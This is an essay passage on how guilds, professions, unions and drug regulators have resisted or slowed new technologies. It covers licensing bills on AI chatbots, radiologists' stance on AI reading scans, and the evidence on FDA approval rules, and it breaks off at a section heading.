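Suppose a machine costs a workshop owner $10,000 and saves $1 on each item, and that defeating the workers or buying them off would cost another $30,000. An owner who sells 5,000 items won't want the machine, so the workers have no reason to organise. At 20,000 items, the savings would exceed the machine's price by $10,000, which is too little to overcome the workers, so they form a guild and block it. At 50,000 items, the owner would have $40,000 left after paying for the machine, which is enough to overcome the guild.

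The theory predicts guilds in middle-sized markets and none in very small or very large ones. Desmet and Parente tested it on 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities without guilds averaged about 10,000 people and cities with guilds averaged about 35,000. Cities that lost their guilds averaged about 45,000.

This evidence fits the theory but is indirect. The data don't record which guilds blocked which machines, and the pattern is weaker in comparisons within a single Italian state. Of the guilds whose cause of ending is known, nine in ten were banned by law. Desmet and Parente answer that governments could do this only after industry had grown strong. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

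Professions may be able to resist AI companies for longer than this theory implies, even though the companies sell to a world market and have far more money than most professions. Textile merchants escaped the guilds by moving work to the countryside, but a client can't so easily escape a licensing law that covers a whole state. Much of the gain from cheaper legal advice would also go to clients, who are as scattered and poorly organised as the consumers who paid for Stigler's oil quotas. Outside competition can weaken resistance where it is able to enter the market. In an example from Desmet and Parente's column for VoxEU, American iron-ore unions gave up restrictive work practices when Brazilian ore began to undercut their employers.

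### A test on twenty technologies

There are no records of how hard people lobbied against technologies such as the telephone, so *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) studies lobbying indirectly, using data on how 20 technologies spread through 23 industrial countries over about two centuries.

They reasoned that makers of an old product will lobby against a new one only if it is a modest improvement, since customers will switch to a vastly better one whatever the rules. Lobbying also works best where politicians risk little by granting favours, for example under military rule or where courts are weak. So if lobbying matters, modest improvements should spread more slowly under such governments, with much less effect on vastly better products.

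The Bessemer process was a great leap in steelmaking. It made five tons in half an hour, while the older method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. Railways were a great leap in countries without navigable rivers, but only a modest one for freight where boats could carry it. In China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic obstructed railways, and the country had 829 kilometres of track by the end of the nineteenth century. Spain, which was almost as autocratic until 1875 but had no such waterways, had about thirteen times as much track.

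Comin and Hobijn found this pattern across their data and estimated that lobbying accounted for about half of the variation in how far the modest improvements had spread. The estimate depends on their judgement of which technologies were great leaps, and the result for courts disappeared in several of their checks. Only one of the 20 technologies, the industrial robot, was mainly labour-saving, so the study is better evidence about firms protecting their products than about workers protecting their jobs.

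If the same holds for AI, a profession could delay software for years when it is slightly cheaper than hiring a member. The profession would have much more trouble delaying software that did a week's work in a minute for a few cents.

### Which occupations won licences

The evidence about workers is more direct. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) records when each state began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. The share of American workers in an occupation that their state licenses has risen from about 5 per cent in 1950 to over 20 per cent today.

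Safety explains part of this. States were more likely to license work in which a mistake could seriously hurt a customer, and they usually did so earlier. But licensing later spread to less risky jobs, and competition had an effect of its own. To separate that effect from other causes, Carollo and colleagues used where earlier migrants had settled and what work they did elsewhere to predict how many European immigrants would enter each occupation in each state. One extra predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the likelihood of regulation by 11 per cent. That would be an enormous inflow, so ordinary competition had a fairly small effect.

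Organisation mattered more. Across nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers and pharmacists, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by an average of about 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The chance was not already rising just before the founding, which suggests that the associations caused the laws. But some people surely founded an association to get a law, so the founding date may only mark the start of a campaign. Civil engineers were an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing, and their state associations had no visible effect.

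States seldom repealed licensing requirements, and they replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as registers and protected job titles, with full licences. They could likewise replace a modest rule on AI in a profession with a stricter one.

### Legal advice from a chatbot

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and many define legal advice very broadly. Taylor Poppe argues in *Law Jobs* that these rules have helped lawyers remain the main source of legal services. Medicine, by contrast, has divided its work among nurses, therapists and technicians. The current US census classification lists 46 occupations among health practitioners and technicians alone, but only six in law.

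The rules can block or delay a company without a court case. Colin Rule, who runs a company that settles disputes online, received a letter from a state bar about unauthorised practice and left that market at once, according to Thomson Reuters. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who has studied licensing boards, described another case in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). A programmer in Tennessee was selling schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people who should not be on the premises. The state's board of alarm installers decided that he needed an alarm installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up in the meantime.

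A New York bill, S7263, would extend the rules to chatbots in many professions at once. Its main sponsor is State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of four Democrats behind it. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she argues that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice faces criminal liability, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot. The list of sponsors doesn't show whether any profession asked for the bill.

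According to the law firm Dechert, the bill would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves for licensed people, which goes far beyond a ban on posing as one. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could sue for the damage they suffered, and that a notice saying the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. The bill had not passed when it went to the Senate's Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

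The opening section's three tests give mixed results. People who can't afford a professional would lose most, because a company facing such lawsuits would probably make its chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose 100,000 tenants a year ask a chatbot about an eviction notice, and only 5,000 of them would pay a lawyer $300 if the chatbot stopped answering. Lawyers would then gain $1.5 million a year in fees, and 95,000 tenants would get no advice. The bill would protect every profession it covers from competition.

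Harm might fall, since some of the answers would have been wrong. But the best-known failures of AI in law came from lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had invented, and their licences did not prevent it. A Californian bill described in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) would deal with this by making lawyers check what the AI wrote. A narrower rule against false claims to hold a licence would stop the impersonation that worries Gonzalez. S7263 therefore combines a sound safety rule with a much wider one that mainly protects incumbents. One merit of its design is that a company whose chatbot caused no damage would pay nothing.

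Some states are loosening their rules on legal services. Utah lets new kinds of legal service operate under supervision, and Arizona has dropped its ban on lawyers sharing fees with non-lawyers. IAALS's *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026) helps regulators write policies on when they will not prosecute unauthorised practice.

### Radiologists and the paid report

In 2020 two professional bodies for American radiologists sent comments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation, even if it only picks out scans that show nothing abnormal. They argued that its performance was uncertain and could vary between hospitals.

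Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, show that this position is also what the radiologists' income would predict. In their model, a provider's gain from AI is

*B* − *θx*

for each case, where *B* is the cost that AI saves, *θ* is the profit on each paid report and *x* is the number of paid reports that AI replaces. Suppose a report earns $20 in profit and AI saves $10 of preparation. While a radiologist still writes the report, *x* is 0 and the practice gains $10. Once the AI writes the report alone, *x* is 1 and the practice loses $10. Support turns into opposition as the AI improves, although patients may be gaining throughout.

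A rule on human review can make up the loss. If radiologists influence that rule too, the model predicts that it will require more reviews than patients would choose, by an amount

*θ*/(*λc*),

where *λ* is the weight that the policymaker gives to patients and *c* measures how quickly unneeded reviews hurt them. Doubling the weight on patients halves the excess. The extra reviews also make providers less hostile to AI, so it spreads further than it would if an independent body set the review rule. Patients then get more AI and pay for reports they don't need.

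Fooken and colleagues don't claim to know the radiologists' motives, but two of their examples fit the model. American radiologists adopted software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying for it in 2001. Large studies found that the software did not improve accuracy, but it did not replace the readings radiologists were paid for. Medicare also pays for an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. If this AI mainly reaches patients who would otherwise not have been screened, it takes little income from anyone.

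The three tests give a different result here than for legal advice. The public pays for compulsory confirmation through taxes and insurance premiums, and the rule protects radiologists who charge by the report. In 2020 the rule probably reduced harm, because few hospitals had good evidence on how AI performed with their own patients. That reason weakens as evidence accumulates. In a Swedish trial whose first results appeared in 2023, one radiologist with AI replaced the usual two for lower-risk mammograms. Reading work fell by 44 per cent, and the screening found at least as many cancers.

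The trial kept one human reader, so it doesn't show whether AI could safely read scans alone. It does suggest a less restrictive rule: a hospital must have a radiologist confirm the AI's readings only until the AI has matched the hospital's radiologists on its own patients. Experience with nurses also supports relaxing supervision. When some American states stopped requiring doctors to supervise nurse anaesthetists, researchers found no evidence of more deaths or complications.

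### Therapy

The safety case is stronger in mental health, where a patient may be in danger and unable to judge the advice. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for paperwork but not to conduct therapy. S7263 also covers mental health workers. The committee that approved it cited growing concern about chatbots in mental health settings as its reason, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

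In June 2026 New York's legislature also passed a bill restricting what chatbots may discuss with minors about mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The Assembly passed it unanimously. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, had also sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill is hard to explain as protection for therapists, since it doesn't restrict what chatbots may discuss with adults.

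The evidence on harm is mixed. Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. But in a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, adults who used a chatbot built for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored those conversations, which an ordinary chatbot company may not do. This evidence supports requiring tests and monitoring more than it supports reserving all therapy for human therapists. A complete ban also hurts patients who would get no therapy without a chatbot.

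### Docks and trucks

Dockworkers have won protection from automation by contract. The International Longshoremen's Association shut ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024. The six-year contract that followed raised wages by 62 per cent, kept a ban on fully automated equipment, and tied some semi-automated equipment to new jobs. The union argued mainly about jobs. A safety argument would be difficult to make, because automation keeps people away from heavy moving machinery.

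This private contract has much the same effect as a regulation, because it covers ports along two coasts and leaves shippers few alternatives. Shippers pay more for slower handling and pass some of the cost on to consumers. The port employers accepted the terms, presumably because a longer strike would have cost them more.

The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, backed two California bills, in 2023 and 2024, that would have required a trained human in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Supporters said that a heavy truck with faulty software could kill many people. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills, saying that state agencies already had the power to keep unsafe trucks off the road. Texas, by contrast, has allowed vehicles without a driver since 2017.

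The best evidence comes from cars. Researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, reported in 2025 that its driverless taxis had far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in that finding, and the result may not hold for loaded trucks on motorways. Requiring a human on board is therefore reasonable while a company gathers evidence on trucks. If the vetoed bills had ended that requirement once trucks passed a stated test, they would have been safer for the public and less useful to the union.

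### What the professions reply

Professionals answer that they offer clients more than the task itself. A client who gets bad advice can sue, and the adviser usually has insurance. The state can revoke a careless or dishonest professional's licence. Professionals also train their successors, as the guilds did, and historians who defend the guilds count this training as a real service.

Liability is the weakest of these reasons for keeping AI out, because a law can make the company liable, as S7263 would. But current law gives doctors a reason to be cautious. Fooken and colleagues note that courts tend to favour a doctor who followed standard practice over one who followed an AI's recommendation. Until legislators change that, a hospital may insist on human review even if nobody lobbies for it.

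A better argument for keeping AI out is that junior lawyers and radiologists learn on simple cases. If AI takes over those cases, there may be too few experts left to handle the hard ones or to notice when the AI is wrong. But a profession could pay for training directly, which would cost clients less than keeping all the simple work for humans.

Accountability matters most where people are entitled to a decision by a particular person. The Californian bill would bar arbitrators, who settle disputes privately, from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI. This rule protects the parties, who chose and paid an arbitrator for his or her judgement. Accountability means much less when a professional approves hundreds of AI reports a day without reading them closely. Even careful reviewers may add little, because some research suggests that radiologists struggle to combine their own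 judgement with an AI's prediction.

Who sets the rule may matter as much as the arguments for it. Allensworth observes that licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession, who know the work well but not the effects of regulation. Boards resisted remote medical appointments for years and accepted them when the pandemic made them necessary.

### What parliaments propose

Legislators have so far shown limited interest in keeping AI out of the workplace. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to classify what speakers wanted to do about AI and jobs.

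| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment and wider adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Radical-left parties supported restriction most clearly. Social democrats leaned towards adoption, and Greens were evenly divided between the two. Radical-right parties sided with business-friendly parties, although earlier research had found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

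Parliamentary speeches don't show how members vote, and less than 1 per cent of them dealt with AI and work. The restriction category also includes mild measures such as consulting workers, so support for outright bans must be well below 21.8 per cent. Professions often get the rules they want through licensing boards and agencies, which the speeches don't capture.

The figure for compensation may matter most. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups block a technology when they don't expect a share of its gains, and almost nobody in these parliaments is offering workers a share of the gains from AI. If they are right, workers who can stop AI with a strike or a licensing rule have good reason to do it while they can.

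## What did approval rules do to new medicines?

American approval rules reduced the number of new medicines and made them more expensive to develop. After Congress began to require proof that a drug works, in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by about 60 per cent. The best comparison suggests that the law roughly doubled the research cost of each one. Small firms suffered most, and the largest seem to have gained. The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the useless or harmful drugs that companies never tried to sell. Later experience suggests that a regulator can speed up approval with little loss of safety, at least for products whose faults are already well known.

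### How a drug reaches American patients

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and that it works. The company tests the drug on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. A few dozen volunteers take it so that researchers can find a safe dose. A few hundred patients take it next, and then a larger trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA aims to review the results in about ten months, or six for priority drugs. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

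Congress built this system in response to disasters. *Certified Safe* describes how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid form of a common antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it didn't object in that time, the company could sell the drug.

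In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on a different complaint, that companies were charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. His proposals made little progress until newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it under the existing law. But doctors had received samples for experimental use, and 17 babies in the United States were born with defects.

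Congress passed Kefauver's amendments in 1962. They required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety, removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over trials on people. The control over trials dealt directly with the thalidomide samples, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide worked as a sedative.

### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman, the economist who extended Stigler's theory, measured the effect of the new law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that from 1951 to 1962 companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year whose active ingredient nobody had sold before, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so comparing the two averages alone might overstate the law's effect.

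Peltzman therefore tried to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. In his model, they want a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions patients buy and how much they spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have:

*n* = *k*(*D* − *N*),

where *n* is the number of new drugs that year, *D* the number companies want, *N* the number already developed, and *k* the share of the gap they close. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about two-thirds. The model explained 80 per cent of the variation in those years, including nearly all of the drop after 1959. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual figure was lower by 25, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

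He then used the prices and sales of new drugs to estimate that each year's missing drugs would have been worth $42 million a year more to patients than they would have paid for them. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a permanent loss of $42 million a year is equivalent to a single loss of $420 million, or about 8 per cent of annual spending on prescriptions.

Peltzman found little sign that the law made up for this by saving patients money on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors would find out within four years that a drug didn't work and stop prescribing it. So if useless drugs had been common before 1962, the new drugs of that period should have lost many of their customers. They lost hardly any, and he estimated that only $400,000 was wasted on them in their first year. In the end, he estimated that the law had the same effect as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

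This study did not count any lives the law saved through greater safety. Its estimate of waste also relies on doctors being able to tell from experience whether a drug works, and they often cannot when patients get better or worse for other reasons. The FDA later had expert panels review the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, nearly a third, ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman mostly left out, but the result still suggests that his figure for waste was far too low.

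### The comparison with Britain

The prediction of 41 drugs a year has a different weakness, which is that Peltzman's model includes demand for drugs but not how hard they are to discover. Its estimate of the law's effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. Researchers might have already found the easiest drugs. Toxicity tests had become more thorough and expensive. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought drug research would have become less adventurous even if the FDA had done nothing.

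Most academic lists of major new drugs also show a decline, although the FDA argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. The share of total drug sales from recent drugs fell from 20 per cent in 1957–61 to 5.5 per cent a decade later.

All these other causes should have affected Britain too. British companies did similar research, and thalidomide had been on sale there. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's companies discovered relative to their research spending. The table gives the number per $10 million, in 1963 dollars.

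| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

By 1966–70 the American figure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level and the British one to about a third. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without the law, then the law cut it roughly in half.

Grabowski and colleagues reached a similar answer with a statistical model. For the years after 1960 it has the form

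ln(*N*/*E*) = *a* − 0.15*t* + *bL*,

where *N* is the number of new drugs, *E* is research spending, *t* is time in years, and *L* is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The 0.15 is Britain's yearly rate of decline. They estimated *b* at −0.85, which means that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by *e*^0.85, or 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures as low as 1.8.

The British figures for the period before the law cover only two years, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But most of the known biases make the estimate too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to meet its rules. The table also shows that when Britain required proof of effectiveness from 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by about a quarter, which supports the result. Regulation was probably a large cause of the decline in new drugs, though not the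 sole cause that Peltzman had claimed it was.

### How the law helped large firms

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) used the same comparison with Britain to examine the effects on small and large companies separately. FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest suffered only a modest decline. The largest apparently benefited overall, because they gained more from weaker competition than they lost in research.

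Suppose patients spend $1 billion a year on ten new drugs that sell equally well, five from one large company and five from small ones. A new rule reduces the large company's drugs to four and the small companies' to one, and total spending falls to $700 million. The large company's sales rise from $500 million to $560 million. If the rule adds less than $60 million to its costs, the company's profit rises, and the increase is rent.

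The 1962 law therefore produced rents even though its main purpose was to protect patients. Large firms gained because testing is partly a fixed cost. They would have gained even if they had never asked for the law, so the gain alone doesn't show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

Large companies also get their drugs approved faster. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested whether political influence explains this, using 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. They collected data on companies' lobbying budgets and found no consistent sign that influence sped up approval. Between 30 and 55 per cent of the advantage came from the FDA staff's familiarity with companies that had applied many times before. Most of the remaining advantage that they could explain came from being among the first with a drug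 for a particular disease.

The regulator's familiarity with large companies is an unintended barrier to entry. A start-up with an excellent drug waits longer for approval than a large company with an equally good one, and the large company can keep some of this advantage even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. The people harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can testify to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually don't know it exists. Carpenter and colleagues add that the FDA cannot undo the damage to its reputation once it approves a dangerous drug, because even a quick recall amounts to admitting a mistake. The agency therefore has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

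Organised patients can press regulators to approve drugs faster. People with AIDS protested against the FDA's delays in the 1980s, and the agency approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, very quickly in 1987. After the pressure eased, the next AIDS drugs took longer, at least until 1992, although some were arguably better. Patients who have a rare disease and aren't organised have less chance of speeding up a review.

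The best standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the FDA must judge 200 drugs, of which 100 work and 100 do not, and trials can't separate them perfectly. A strict standard lets through only 2.5 useless drugs on average but rejects 15 good ones. A lenient standard lets through 15 useless drugs and rejects 2.5 good ones. (These figures assume a trial in which a drug that works scores three standard errors higher, on average, than one that does not.)

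For a mild disease that already has a good treatment, approving a useless drug might do four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting a good drug might do four times as much harm as approving a useless one.

| | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 2.5 | 15 |
| Good drugs rejected | 15 | 2.5 |
| Total harm, mild disease | 25 | 62.5 |
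| Total harm, deadly disease | 62.5 | 25 |

In general, the regulator should choose the standard that minimises

*pαA* + (1 − *p*)*βR*,

where *p* is the share of drugs that don't work, *α* the chance of approving one of these, *A* the harm from doing so, *β* the chance of rejecting a drug that works, and *R* the harm from that. For a trial of a given size, a lower *α* means a higher *β*.

The economists Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat applied this method in 2019 to 25 of the deadliest diseases in America, using national data on the death and disability each causes. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients within a year or so, they found the best figure was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which usually progresses slowly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the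 usual standard was slightly too lenient.

The exact percentages depend on how much harm a useless drug is assumed to do. A standard that let through a quarter of useless drugs would also leave doctors unsure which drugs worked, and companies would have less reason to develop good ones. Whatever the exact figures, a single standard for every disease will be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others. The FDA partly accepts this, and for some serious diseases it approves drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and asks for proof of longer survival later.

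### Faster reviews after 1992

By the early 1990s the FDA was taking about two years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By the end of the decade review times had roughly halved, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and three colleagues compared the gains and losses from faster drug approval. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an upper limit on the harm, they counted all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life. Even with the lowest estimate of the benefit and the highest estimate of the harm, patients gained two and a half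 times as much as they lost.

In the same year, Carpenter and two other colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. The fees also make the agency depend on the industry it regulates, so some people worry about capture. Still, the reform is good evidence that some of the old delay came from a shortage of staff and protected nobody.

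In *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026), Philipson makes a much larger claim, that cutting one year from a "decade-long approval process" would create about $10 trillion in economic value. The decade includes years of trials, many of which a careful company would run even without a regulator. The total also relies on an estimate that medical products are worth to patients about 15 times their price. If the true multiple were half that, patients' gains would be roughly half as large. The fee reform is stronger evidence for faster reviews, because people could observe its results.

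### Regulation and the cost of research

Companies spend far more on a new drug now than they did in the 1960s. According to one estimate cited by Grabowski and colleagues, the cost rose nearly tenfold between 1962 and 1972, from $1.2 million to $11.5 million. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi, Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated that a new drug cost $2.6 billion. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and two colleagues put the typical cost at about $1 billion.

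DiMasi's figure came from confidential data supplied by ten companies, which critics could not check. Wouters used public financial reports for 63 drugs, many of them from smaller companies. Both totals include the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In DiMasi's estimate, almost half of the $2.6 billion is this cost of waiting, so a rule that lengthens development can be expensive even if it requires little extra work. But neither figure measures the cost of regulation, since companies would do some testing anyway.

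Jack Scannell and three colleagues looked at the longer record in 2012. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the pattern Eroom's law. ("Eroom" is Moore, as in Moore's law of ever cheaper computing, spelled backwards.)

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes. The first is that new drugs must beat an ever larger stock of good, cheap, old ones. They compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles, and the Beatles' records were free. The second is that regulators tighten the rules after each disaster but rarely loosen them, even after long periods without one. The third is companies' habit of adding money and staff to projects, and the fourth is too much faith in testing huge numbers of chemicals against a single biological target.

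The 1962 law can't explain a decline that began in the 1950s. Grabowski and colleagues' American data also show productivity falling by about 10 per cent a year before 1960. The decline stopped around 2010, even though the requirement to prove effectiveness was still in force. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Regulation can add a large cost suddenly, as it did in 1962, but scientific progress and competition from old drugs determine most of the trend over decades.

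### What happened when device rules became lighter

Medical devices provide better evidence, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company usually has to supply clinical evidence for a Class III device, such as a pacemaker. It normally has to show that a Class II device is much like one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II one.

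Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device to a lower regulatory class. He compared them with similar devices whose rules stayed the same, and found no sign that trends in the two groups had differed beforehand. He also left out Class III changes that manufacturers had requested, since a manufacturer may ask for lighter rules just when it has a new product ready.

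After the FDA moved certain medical devices from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose to between 2.4 and 4.2 times their previous level. The number of firms entering the field for the first time rose sevenfold. Soft contact lenses were among these devices, and the change led to a patent worth $930 million. Serious injuries and deaths linked to the devices rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance.

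Moving devices from Class II to Class I, which removed review altogether, had a smaller effect on innovation. New entry rose by 72 per cent, the prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent, and serious injuries and deaths went down.

Rogers attributes much of this improvement to the courts. A manufacturer whose device has been through FDA review can often cite the review as a defence when an injured patient sues. A Class I manufacturer has no such defence, so it has more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement occurred mainly among large firms. This fits the explanation, because a small firm can escape a large claim by going bankrupt.

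All of these devices were familiar products with known faults. Rogers found that relaxing the rules early in a technology's life could increase risk, so his results don't support releasing an entirely new kind of device without review. They do suggest that the FDA keeps many older devices under rules that are no longer necessary.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to sell a new kind of high-risk medical device spent about seven months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed it. She estimated the cost of that delay at 7 per cent or more of the total cost of bringing the device to market. The extra time had little to do with how new the technology was. Approval became noticeably faster once the FDA published guidelines on what evidence it wanted, so part of the delay came from companies and reviewers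 not yet knowing what to test. The opposite seems to be true of drugs, since Carpenter and colleagues found faster approval for the first drug to treat a disease.

### Approval as a source of trust

Carpenter has also argued that approval can help companies by giving buyers confidence. Suppose half of all new drugs cure a disease, which is worth $1,000 to a patient, and half do nothing. Patients who can't tell the drugs apart will pay only $500, the average value. If a real cure costs $600 per patient to develop and make, no company will sell one, and only the useless drugs will remain. If a trusted regulator removes the useless drugs, patients will pay up to $1,000 and an honest company can make a profit.

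A private company could sell the same service, but doctors might distrust a tester paid by the drug's manufacturer. If patients paid instead, the results would soon reach people who hadn't paid. Peltzman raised this possibility in a footnote and accepted that, in principle, the 1962 law could increase the number of new drugs for this reason.

His data show the opposite. A year after launch, a new drug typically had 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in its category before the law and 3.9 per cent after it. If proof of effectiveness had made doctors much more confident, new drugs should have sold better.

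This doesn't refute Carpenter's argument as a whole, because the FDA had reviewed drugs for safety since 1938, and the record number of new drugs in the 1950s appeared under that system. Patients may have needed a regulator to trust new drugs at all, but may have gained little extra trust from the stricter rules of 1962. No rich country has recently gone without drug approval, so nobody can measure how much trust would be lost without it.

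The argument works best where buyers can't judge quality even after using the product. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the pill cured them. A programmer who uses an AI model to write code finds out quickly if the code fails, but can't tell whether the model would help somebody else build a weapon.

### Turmoil at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

In the last two years the FDA has tried to approve some drugs much faster while losing many of its drug reviewers. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. By November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Drug developers found the agency harder to deal with, even though Congress had not changed the standard for approval.

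Marty Makary, FDA commissioner from 2025, introduced vouchers that promised a review in one to two months for drugs that served "national priorities". Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026 (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The health department says the pilot continues, but Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA had quietly shelved it and seemed to have stopped publishing its letters explaining why it turned drugs down.

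A voucher that cut a drug's review from ten months to two would bring in about $670 million sooner if the drug earned $1 billion a year. Awarding vouchers case by case invites rent-seeking, as it did with the import licences Krueger studied. The 1992 fee system avoided most of this problem by speeding up reviews for every company.

Kyle Diamantas, who became acting head of the FDA after Makary, backtracked on policies Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The White House withdrew its nominee for permanent commissioner in November. Sara Brenner then became acting head, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no full-time commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

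The government still wants faster approval. It plans to speed up clinical trials through Operation Trialblazer, partly because America is losing trials to China, but Bilodeau, in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, doubts that this will be enough. In October the FDA also promised more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases, which Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, described as part of a wider "reset". This flexibility fits the case for varying the standard of proof. But if Carpenter is right about trust, frequent changes of leadership and policy could weaken some of the confidence that makes approval valuable to companies. Blum and Rubin (2026), in *Political interference threatens drug safety standards*, warn that politics is already putting safety standards at risk.

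### What AI proposals borrow

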